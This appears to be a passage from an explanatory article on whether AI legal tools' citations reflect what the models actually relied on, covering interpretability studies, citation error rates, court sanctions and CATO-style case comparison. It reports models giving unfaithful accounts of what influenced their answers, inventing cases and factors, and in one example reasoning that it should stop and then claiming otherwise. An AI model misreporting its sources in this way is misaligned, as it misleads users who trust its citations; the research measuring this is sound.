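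The activations at the answer word were not among the strongest influences on the citation, as they should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, which restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and barely affected the accuracy of its answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be at least partly separate. The study did not map how the model produces the answer, so it doesn't show how far the two overlap.

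It also covers only one model, which cites poorly. On questions that needed several documents, Llama cited exactly the right ones about 0.1% of the time before the researchers intervened and 2.4% afterwards. Still, name matching is a plausible shortcut for a model to learn, because a document that mentions Uganda is usually the right source for a question about Uganda. But in a legal database, hundreds of judgments may mention non-disclosure agreements, and a match doesn't show who won.

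### Finding CATO's factors in a model

A model's citations may not reveal its reasons, so researchers could try to find the reasons in its activations. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 CATO factors in the activations of three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a language model write nearly 7,000 short passages that each expressed a chosen factor, plus about 900 that expressed none. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations alone whether a passage contained it.

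The classifiers were almost perfect, with an AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a passage with the factor above one without it) between 0.998 and 1. But a classifier given only the words and word pairs in each passage, and no activations, was also almost perfect. The passages were two to four sentences long, and some factors have distinctive vocabulary. The result therefore doesn't show that the models represent any legal content beyond the wording.

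Zhang and Ashley also broke the activations down into thousands of learned features and looked for the best one for each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was best for F16, that others could work out the secret from the product, and for F25, that the defendant did work it out that way. Those are different facts in a trade-secret case. The buyer might show that anyone could have worked out the manufacturer's design by taking the product apart, while the manufacturer uses documents to prove that he copied it from her drawings.

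A model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can read from it. The activations might clearly encode the manufacturer's agreement (F4), and the model might still answer "yes" because her story sounds like those of people who win. Zhang and Ashley suggest suppressing a factor's feature and checking whether the model's output changes, but they have not yet done so. If that worked on real judgments, it would give lawyers some of the insight into a language model that they already have into CATO.

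### Tests on legal text

Apart from Command R+, these experiments used small open models, and the texts were mostly encyclopedia entries, web pages and synthetic passages. A few studies have used real legal material. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads an excerpt from an American judgment and chooses which of five holdings belongs in it. When the researchers replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe", the choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of the excerpts that named a precedent, depending on the model.

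The rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the holding, so this apparent evidence that the models ignore precedents may be weak. A lawyer who read the same excerpt with the name blacked out might also choose correctly.

A more telling task used real non-disclosure agreements. Six models had to decide whether a contract contained a particular obligation, and the researchers then asked about a different obligation for the same contract. They selected twelve contracts where the right answer was yes for one obligation and no for the other. The models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of these cases, although their reasoning usually mentioned the obligation in question. Some of the failures must be plain mistakes, since accuracy on the whole task was between 58% and 77%. But a model that mentions the obligation and gives the same answer whichever obligation it is asked about cannot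 be relying on the obligation.

Sadhu and colleagues supplied the texts directly, without retrieval. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, studied a setup closer to a legal-advice system. They used 1,116 questions about European human rights law, passages retrieved from judgments, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each passage an influence score by removing passages in different combinations and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changed. These scores had almost no correlation with the passages' similarity to the question, which is what retrieval software usually selects passages by.

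Elganayni and Saleh then trained a small program to rank passages by predicted influence. Among the 50 passages retrieved for a question, those cited by legal experts moved up from an average rank of 37.4 to about 11 or 12. This is encouraging because it suggests that the passages that change a model's answer tend to be the ones a lawyer would choose. Valvoda and Cotterell found little sign of such a match for training cases. However, Elganayni and Saleh did not test whether the models cited the passages that had influenced them, and their "citation faithfulness" score measures whether the cited passages support the answer.

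One of their examples shows why reliance alone is not enough. The question was about disclosure under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, but eight of the ten retrieved passages were about the media and Article 10, on freedom of expression. The model presented the wrong doctrine, yet its citations might have been faithful to passages that were irrelevant to the question.

### Asking the model what it used

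A user might ask the system which document mattered most. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B this for 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, each with about nine documents. He then removed the documents one at a time to find which had the largest effect. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for a blind guess. Larger models also tended to shift less in response to documents. In the trend he fitted to ten models, the average shift falls by about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

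Documents that the model doesn't cite can also affect its answer. In one example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a small model answered correctly, but one of the sources it cited had little effect on the output, while seven uncited ones changed it. The count of seven should be treated with some caution, because the method sets its threshold for influence so that roughly half of the passages in any example will pass.

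Much stronger models have the same difficulty reporting what they used, at least outside law. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions, added a suggested answer from the user, and told the models to end by naming any information their answer depended on. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included and at most once in four attempts when it was not. When the suggestion was influential, Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed it 10% of the time and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5.5 disclosed it 55% of the time, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

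A model may treat a retrieved judgment differently from a user's suggestion. But the manufacturer faces the same problem as these users, because she can't tell from the answer's agreement with case A whether the system would have given the same answer without that case.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) offers less direct evidence about retrieved documents. It compares systems that answer scientific questions. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers, but scored only 0.417 for how well the cited documents supported them. A system with extra steps to correct its citations scored 0.758. The paper infers that GPT-5.5 answered mainly from its training. That may well be right, but a low support score could also mean that the model used the documents and misread them.

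Zhou and colleagues improved models' reports of what their answers depended on by fine-tuning four open models on examples labelled by whether removing a piece of information had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these reports rose from 0.49, where chance is 0.5, to 0.86. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which are closer to retrieved documents, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training that rewards correct answers did not change how Khan and Bhuyan's agents cited sources, so developers who want faithful citations will probably have to train for them directly.

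### Whether an unfaithful citation matters

If case A is good law and fits her facts, the manufacturer may not care whether the model used it to reach "yes" or found it afterwards. Judges, too, may reach a decision first and find the supporting law afterwards. The legal realists, a group of American scholars and judges active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that legal rules often don't determine the result, and that judges respond to the facts first and supply the legal reasons later. One of them, the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson, wrote in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about the just solution. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha, who argues that realism's insights are now part of mainstream debate about judging.

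A precedent stands even if the judge may have started from a hunch. By the same standard, a language model's citation should count if the case supports the answer. Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar view and proposes gathering evidence for and against a model's legal output instead of trying to explain the model. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds the practical point that a model's explanation of itself is also generated text, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the answer.

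This argument is largely right for a lawyer who checks everything. It is weaker for someone who can't finish the checks and takes the citation as a sign that the system looked up the law before answering. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about such users, who depend on AI for specialised information and can do little to verify it.

A successful check is also less informative when the model chooses the case after the answer. If the model picks case A because it supports "yes", the manufacturer will find that case A supports "yes", whether or not the answer is sound. In a large enough collection of judgments, the model could probably have found a case for "no" as well. Judges can be selective too, but they have usually heard the losing side's lawyer argue from opposing cases, and have to address those arguments or risk an appeal.

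Lawyers can hold later courts to a judge's written reason even if it began as a hunch, but users can't hold a language model to a case it cited without relying on it. This is the most important difference between the two. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that her agreement covers only written drawings, and that she showed the buyer a physical model. If the system's first answer relied on case A, she could read what that court decided about the scope of the agreement and work out whether the answer should change. If it didn't, reading case A won't help her predict the system's new answer, which might be "yes" again with a different case cited.

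Even a faithful citation offers only limited help with this. If removing case A changed the answer, that would show only that the model relied on it for that question as worded. HYPO compares every dispute with its cases by the same rules, but a language model that relied on case A may rely on something else when the user rephrases the question.

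## Whether the cited case exists, supports the claim and is still good law

To test premise 2, the manufacturer must check whether case A exists, then whether it supports the sentence the system attached to it, and then whether later courts have overruled it. Each check requires more access to legal sources and more legal skill than the one before.

### Looking the case up

An American citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives a volume, a series of law reports (here the second series of the Federal Reporter) and a page. To check it, the manufacturer types it into a database and sees whether the name, court and year all match those in the answer, because a model can attach a real number to the wrong case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which "995 F.2d 348" follows the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, although it belongs to *Malcolm v. National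 Gypsum Co.* English citations go wrong in the same way. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026), the judge notes that the number given for a case called *C v C* appears to belong to another case, which concerned disclosure in family proceedings.

She also has to get the judgment from somewhere other than the chatbot. The best-known warning is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which is listed in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

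How easily users can find a cited case depends on the country. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, which a non-profit runs for the country's law societies. According to Liu and colleagues, it covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United Kingdom, the National Archives publishes judgments for free, including *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. The government's website also publishes employment appeal decisions for free, and it posted the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr John Grantham v Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole Council* (2026) on the day of the decision.

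The United States has no equivalent. The federal courts' own system, PACER, charges by the page. CourtListener, a free database run by a non-profit, has gaps. When Liu and colleagues looked up citations from their test material there, 132 correct ones returned nothing. A user who finds nothing there therefore can't tell whether the model invented the case or the database lacks it. To find out, she may need a commercial service, which can charge up to $100 per query, unless a law library offers free access.

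If a cited case turns out to be invented, the user has to find other support for the legal claim or drop it along with the citation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a filing was resubmitted to a federal court in Oregon with the fake cases deleted but the statements of law still in place. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

### Finding out what the case says

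A case may exist and still not support the claim. To check, the manufacturer has to open case A, find the right passage and work out whose view it expresses. Suppose she finds the sentence "an agreement of this kind protects everything the parties discussed". The judge may be stating the law or summarising the plaintiff's argument before rejecting it. The sentence might also come from a dissent, where a judge explains why they disagreed with the result. Even if the majority is stating its own view, the sentence may be only a side remark, for example if the court only had to decide whether the defendant ever signed.

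The cited passage can be hard to find. Lawyers cite the exact page, but the official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free copies may not have them. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' software retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. A user whose copy lacks page numbers may have to read the whole judgment.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, catalogue ways a summary can go wrong. They had a language model write accurate one-line summaries of 85 decisions of New York's highest court, then distort those summaries. Some distortions reversed the outcome or credited the majority's ruling to the dissent. Others changed a condition, so that "admissible if" became "admissible regardless of". Others still added something plausible that the decision never mentions, such as an earlier case or the date of a motion.

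The language models that Demir and Canbaz tested were better at spotting claims that the cited decision contradicted than claims it didn't support. People probably have the same difficulty. A single sentence can show that the court said the opposite, but a reader has to read the whole decision to be sure that the court never said something.

A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than an invented one. Liu and colleagues give an example from *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania. In a brief filed in May 2025, the defendant's attorney wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* exists, and a search for the citation brings it up under the right name. But the opinion contains nothing on that point, so only someone who read it would notice the error.

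Checking only that cited cases exist can miss most of the errors in a document. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* describes an opponent without a lawyer who cited 46 cases. Nine were fictitious, and the document misrepresented the other 37, which were real. Looking up each case to see whether it existed would have caught only the nine. This account comes from the opposing side, but the firm had to search the databases and give the tribunal a table of the errors.

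Checking whether a case supports a claim is also slow. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) hired law students and a paralegal to answer legal questions from Canadian judgments, and later asked them to judge whether documents retrieved by AI systems were relevant. The researchers expected the second task to be quicker, but it took over an hour per question. Writing answers had taken two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or roughly 20 minutes each. The checkers had to review results from several systems, so a user with one answer would have less to read, but also less training.

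### Measured error rates

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites two earlier studies that still appear in most discussions of the subject. Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models questions about real federal cases, and the models hallucinated, or gave false information, at least 58% of the time. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, including some that their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. Those tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

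Liu and colleagues tested the common expectation that invented cases would disappear as models improved. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its number.

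The rate of bad citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one bad one, if errors fell at random across citations. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to find in free databases. The requests imitated filings that had already got people into trouble, so ordinary questions might produce fewer errors. The study covers models only up to late 2025, so it doesn't show how today's compare.

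Liu and colleagues' rates leave out real cases cited for the wrong point. Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring such errors. They put 532 questions to three models that answered from retrieved Canadian judgments, split each answer into separate claims, and had another model decide whether the retrieved documents supported each claim. Between 23% and 29% of the claims had no support. Even when the researchers gave the models only material from the judgments that the human experts had relied on, 20% to 25% of the claims had no support.

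Not all of these unsupported claims were wrong. The researchers examined 25 from each of two set-ups and judged 40% to be hallucinations in one and 58% in the other. Most of the rest were fair conclusions or summaries whose wording was too far from the original for the automatic check to match. If those shares hold for all the unsupported claims, about 9% and 12% of all claims, respectively, were real errors, though 25 is a small sample and Zhao and colleagues give a wider range of 8% to 29%. The errors included misapplied legal tests, rules credited to the wrong judgment, and confusion between "shall not" and "may not". Asking questions in a lay person's style made no consistent difference to how well the documents supported the answers.

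Demir's own experiment helps explain such errors. As in Sadhu and colleagues' test, models had to choose the holding that belonged in an excerpt from an American opinion. For 1,670 of the 5,314 excerpts, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models available in October 2026 still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those excerpts. Most of the six were small and cheap, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current systems may do much better. But when no available case answers a question, a model that makes this mistake will tend to offer the nearest case instead of indicating that none does.

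| Study | Systems | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | General-purpose models | False information about a federal case | At least 58% of answers |
| Magesh and colleagues | Commercial research tools | Hallucination in the answer | 17–33% of queries |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models, 2023–2025 | No such case, or name and number don't match | 1.2% to about 25% of citations |
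| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 with retrieval | Claim without support in the retrieved judgments | 23–29% of claims |
| Demir | Six models, October 2026 | Picking a holding when none was right | 38–86% of excerpts |

Comparing the rates can't show whether tools have improved, because each study counted something different. A tool could score close to zero on Liu and colleagues' measure and still do badly on Zhao and colleagues'.

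### Whether later courts have overruled it

Checking whether a case is still good law requires information that isn't in the judgment. Lawyers use a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that overruled, limited or criticised it. The two best-known American citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, belong to the subscription services Lexis and Westlaw. According to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener doesn't include information about whether a precedent is still good law.

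Without a citator, the manufacturer could search a free database for later decisions that mention case A and read what each one says about it, which is a lot of reading. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the typical case that GPT-4o cited had been cited at least 105 times, and the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times. The database also has gaps, so a decision overruling case A may exist even if she finds none. A later court can also reject a rule without naming every case that applied it, and a legislature can change the law without mentioning any case.

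A citator speeds up the search, but she still has to interpret its warnings. A court might have overruled case A on how long a non-disclosure agreement lasts without changing what the case says about negotiations, which is the part she relies on. Or the warning may come from a court in another state that declined to follow case A, which doesn't change the law in hers. She has to read the later decision and identify its holding, so the third check requires repeating the second on a new case.

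Recent studies provide very little evidence of how often AI systems cite cases that are no longer good law. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five types, none of which covers overruled cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored the age of a decision and the rank of the court, and Demir notes that his experiment doesn't cover overruled cases. In earlier work, Demir and Canbaz tested how well language models classify later decisions' treatment of a precedent. Demir concludes from that work that some misclassifications matter far more than others. A model does little harm if it labels a case "distinguished" when a later court followed it, but a user could lose her claim if the model labels an overruled case "followed".

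There are two reasons to expect AI tools to cite overruled cases. Retrieval software finds judgments by their resemblance to the user's question, which doesn't change when a higher court overrules them. A model that answers without retrieval may have been trained on thousands of approving discussions of a famous old case but few mentions of the decision that overruled it. A citation can therefore pass the first two checks, and count as correct in every study in the table, even though the rule it supports is no longer law.

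### Citations that courts have caught

Charlotin's database gives an idea of how often these errors reach court. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. According to Demir, it had 2,203 by 19 October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred suspected and confirmed cases the same month.

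People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. Of the 1,492 entries Vaquill counted on 12 October 2026, 885 (59%) involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. A year earlier, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford also found that people without lawyers made up the majority, in an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. The rise could come from more use of AI, closer checking by courts, or Charlotin's growing network of informants. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The database probably undercounts these errors, because a judge or opposing lawyer has to read the authority to find one, whereas a clerk can find an invented case with a search.

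### What courts expect of people without lawyers

Courts have generally held people without lawyers responsible for what they file. One of the earliest entries in Charlotin's database, from Maine in June 2023, concerns a self-represented litigant who cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs. Liu and colleagues point out that American judges have acknowledged that such litigants often don't know AI can invent cases and can't afford commercial databases. But courts have responded mainly with sanctions, dismissals and, in some places, a duty to disclose AI use.

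Texas has proposed a duty to verify like Connecticut's. Demir describes a June 2026 draft under which anyone who signs a filing would be vouching that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lay person would then have to vouch for her reading of what a court held, as well as for the existence of the case.

British courts have mostly issued warnings. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited* reports one from Sheriff Principal Nigel Ross, who had dismissed the appeal of a woman who represented herself and cited fictitious cases. Lee's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* discusses another, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave in September 2026 after it received a 300-page argument written with ChatGPT. Its author would have had a great many statements to verify, leaving the other side and the judge to check any that the author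 skipped.

Lawyers don't always check either, although they have the training and usually the databases to do so. Simpson's *High Court warns lawyers over AI use after 'fake' cases cited* describes a solicitor who relied on his client's research, which apparently included 18 fictitious cases. Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court* describes a junior who took the text of a court rule from an AI system and did not check it, although the system's output included advice to do so. Two senior colleagues admitted they hadn't checked it before the letter went out.

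Judges have begun to worry about the volume of AI-written material as much as its accuracy. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) quotes a warning that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal gave in October 2026. In England, Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice, has suggested a strict page limit for people who represent themselves, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026). He wants to help judges who are struggling with AI-drafted claims, but a limit would also leave litigants with fewer citations to check.

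## Whether the case fits the user's facts, and which cases were left out

Even if case A exists, supports the system's claim and is still good law, it may not fit the manufacturer's dispute (premise 3), or a case she hasn't seen may point more strongly the other way (premise 4). Reading case A more closely can't settle either question, because the answers depend on facts about her business and on cases the system didn't cite.

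### What the facts amount to

Suppose the manufacturer kept her drawings in a locked drawer but left a copy on a shared drive that every employee could open. CATO has a factor for plaintiffs who took security measures (F6) and another for those who took none (F19). Someone has to decide which factor applies to her, if either does. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the law treats her precautions as adequate, so choosing the factor is already a legal judgment.

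That choice determines which precedents help her. In case A, the plaintiff won with a non-disclosure agreement (F4) despite having disclosed the secret in negotiations (F1). In case C, the plaintiff also had security measures (F6). Under the result model, in which a precedent requires a win for anyone with at least as strong a case, each of the three possible labels leads to a different result.

| Label for the drawer and the drive | Does case A force a win? | Does case C force a win? |
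|---|---|---|
| F6, security measures | Yes | Yes |
| Neither factor | Yes | No |
| F19, no security measures | No | No |

Whoever codes the dispute chooses the row, and the comparison gives no reasons for that choice.

In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe legal decisions as having two stages, in which a court ascribes factors to the case and then weighs them. They argue that explanations in AI and law usually leave out the first stage. Most research since HYPO has taken the factors as given, so its explanations cover only the weighing.

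*Arco Industries v. Chemcast*, a dispute over a grommet (a ring that lines a hole), illustrates the problem. Arco had disclosed its information to outsiders (F10), competitors knew it (F20), and others could work it out from the product (F16). All three factors favour the defendant, so an explanation based on factors is short and correct. But Arco had argued that its patent covered Chemcast's product, which amounted to claiming that its own grommet was unique (F15) and that Chemcast's was identical (F18). The court rejected the argument because the patent described a recess that Chemcast's grommet didn't have. Arco would have wanted to know why F15 and F18 did not apply, which a list of the factors that did apply doesn't explain.

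In *A. H. Emery v. Marcan Products*, the court held that the defendants knew the information was confidential (factor F21), even though they had never signed a non-disclosure agreement. It reasoned that they had learned the information as employees who owed their employer a duty of fidelity.

Mumford and colleagues propose that users should be able to ask "why?" about any factor in an explanation and "why not?" about any factor missing from it. A system can answer some of these questions by citing precedents. For example, if an earlier court treated a 15-month absence as a long stay, a 17-month absence is one too. HYPO's eight-step scale of security measures might support a similar answer about the locked drawer. But the researchers doubt that this approach would work for details as specific as the recess in a grommet.

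A precedent may also fail to fit even when all its factors match. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) repeats Berman and Hafner's 1991 point that the support a precedent gives depends on the stage at which the court decided it. If a defendant won on a procedural point, the decision may not help a later defendant with the same facts whose case goes to a full hearing. Case A would have a similar weakness if the court had only refused to dismiss the claim at the outset, when judges generally assume that the plaintiff's account is true. A record that contains only the factors and the winner would not show the stage at which the case was decided.

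### Whether language models assign the right factors

Language models can now do some of the labeling of factors that CATO left to people. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gray and colleagues had GPT-3.5 suggest factors for sentences in court opinions about drug searches during traffic stops. Expert annotators worked faster with the suggestions, did no worse, and did not come to rely on them completely, but a lay user has no expert to correct the suggestions.

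Zhang and Ashley used passages labelled by other models to search for CATO's factors inside language models. With the labels hidden, human judgments matched the models' on 217 of 220 passages (98.6%). The test was easy because the passages were very short, and a model had written all but twelve of them to express a particular factor. The researchers had also discarded any model-written passage whose intended factor the labelling models did not confirm. A typical passage for F19 describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. It is much less clear whether F19 applies to the manufacturer, which used both a locked drawer and an open drive.

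Real disputes appear to be harder. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system for a Dutch rule that lets the person managing a bankrupt estate undo transactions that harmed creditors. A conventional program applies the rule, and a language model reads similar past judgments to decide whether the rule's vaguer terms are met. On ten hand-coded cases, the system handled most terms reasonably well but struggled to decide whether the debtor knew, or ought to have known, that creditors would lose out. Retrieving more judgments made no clear difference, although ten cases are too few to detect a modest effect. The system ran on fairly recent models, including GPT-5.5. Trade-secret disputes raise a similar question about the defendant's knowledge, which CATO records as F21.

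A user's own account is harder to code than a judgment, in which a judge has already selected the relevant facts. The manufacturer might write only that she kept her drawings safe.

### Facts the user leaves out

Lay users may omit facts because they don't know which ones matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LexPilot* with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student spent two minutes reading the claims and facts of a real Chinese civil case, then described it from memory in a message asking for legal advice. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, while the others included 68.1%. The groups were very small, and the students were describing other people's disputes. The manufacturer would remember her own dispute better, but she might be tempted to omit facts that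 hurt her.

The researchers then gave three advanced models messages that lacked essential details. The models explicitly told the user that something was missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and went straight to predicting the outcome 34.4% to 41.3% of the time.

For the main test, the researchers turned 432 judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one missing the details that the dispute depended on. Models could question a simulated client before predicting the court's decision on each claim. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the courts, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

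| Model | Incomplete account | After asking questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions closed about 40% of the gap in scores between incomplete and complete accounts for Claude Opus 5, and about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irrelevant questions seemed to lower scores. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a dialogue that didn't bring out the missing facts, its score fell to 0.386, lower than with no questions. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 had two chances to ask a relevant question that the client could answer, but didn't ask one in about 26% of consultations.

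The simulated client cooperated fully and knew the missing facts. A real user may misunderstand the question, not know the answer or prefer not to give it. Even with the complete account, the best model fell well short of perfect agreement with the courts, so missing facts explain only part of the error.

### How well models compare cases

Once someone has settled the factors, comparing two cases means following rules. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well language models follow them. They gave the models pairs of invented trade-secret cases, each already coded with four factors, along with CATO's factor hierarchy. A conventional program worked out the correct answers. There were three tasks with 253 items each:

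- List every distinction between the cases.
- Decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a given distinction, and whether the opponent could downplay it.
- Find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not downplay.

All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored from 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92.1% (GPT-5) on judging a single distinction. They scored from 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34.0% (Qwen3) on finding all the significant ones, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. A separate Qwen3 model that answers without this reasoning step scored 30.0% on judging a single distinction and zero on finding all the significant ones.

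The low scores partly reflect strict marking, because an answer with a single mistake counted as wrong. Qwen3 judged single distinctions correctly 78.7% of the time. If a pair of cases had four distinctions and Qwen3's errors were independent, the model would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual score of 34%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 72%, far above its actual score, so GPT-5 must have had some other difficulty with the full task.

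These mistakes are hard to notice. In one, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified identical products (F18) as a significant distinction because it missed another factor in the precedent that supported the same legal issue, the defendant's use of invasive techniques (F22). A lay user would have seen a plausible statement that identical products set the two cases apart.

On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong (an average of 4,456 tokens) than when it was right (3,081), perhaps because the harder items took longer.

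These models date from May to August 2025, and no later study appears to have repeated the test with newer ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and one that can run code could apply the rules exactly, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. But the results show that a model can list every difference correctly and still misjudge which ones matter. A lay user can check the list fairly easily but is much less able to tell whether the model has weighed the differences correctly.

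### Invented factors and arguments that should not exist

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues also tested eight language models in May 2025 by asking them to write three-ply arguments like HYPO's. Each argument involved a new case and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. GPT-4.1 then read the arguments and recorded which factors the models had attributed to each case.

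Most models invented few factors. GPT-4o's errors amounted to 0.4% of the factors supplied, or roughly one in every eight arguments. The worst model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had an error rate of 8.6%, or about three per argument. In one example, GPT-4o attributed a factor to a precedent that didn't have it, which can make a precedent look closer to the user's case than it is.

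Omissions were more common. The arguments mentioned between 42% (GPT-4o mini) and 85% (GPT-4o) of the available factors. A good argument doesn't have to mention every factor, so a low figure is not always a fault. But the researchers also found arguments that left out shared factors and distinctions their own side needed.

The models did worst when there was no argument to make. In 30 of the tests, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models were instructed to say so and stop. Five of the eight models stopped less than a quarter of the time. The DeepSeek-trained model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases shared no factors, then claimed that they shared two.

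Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, added a second model that checks each argument and can order the first to stop. They tested it on 90 sets of shorter cases in which, again, the new case shared no factors with the precedents. The table shows how often the four models tested in both studies correctly stopped.

| Model | About 12 factors per case, one model | About 5 factors per case, one model | About 5 factors per case, with a checker |
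|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% | 11.1% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 0% | 42.2% |

The checker helped every model, but some still wrote most of the arguments they should have refused. Most surprisingly, GPT-4o usually declined in the first study but never did in the second without a checker. The studies used different instructions and cases of different lengths, so a model that declines in one system may not decline in another. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well follow such instructions more reliably. Zhang and Ashley also acknowledge that they started from cases already coded as factors, which simplifies a difficult task of interpretation.

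### Correct citations and wrong advice

The manufacturer told the system about her agreement (F4), the identical product (F18) and the disclosure (F1). She didn't mention that anyone could work out her design by taking the product apart (F16), because she didn't know it mattered. On the facts she gave, case A forces a win for her.

That conclusion depends on things she never told the system. Case A has only one of CATO's 13 defendant factors (F1), so it forces a win only if the other twelve are absent from her dispute. The system treated her silence as a "no" to all twelve. She may not know some of the answers, such as whether the buyer developed his product independently (F17).

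Once F16 is included, case A no longer forces a win. The system did not cite case B, another invented precedent. The plaintiff in case B had a non-disclosure agreement, security measures and an identical product on her side, but she lost because she had disclosed the design in negotiations and others could work it out from the product.

| Factor | Favours | The manufacturer's account | Her actual case | Case A (plaintiff won) | Case B (defendant won) |
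|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Disclosed in negotiations | Defendant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F4 Agreement not to disclose | Plaintiff | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F6 Security measures | Plaintiff | | | | yes |
| F16 Can be reverse-engineered | Defendant | | yes | | yes |
| F18 Identical products | Plaintiff | yes | yes | | yes |

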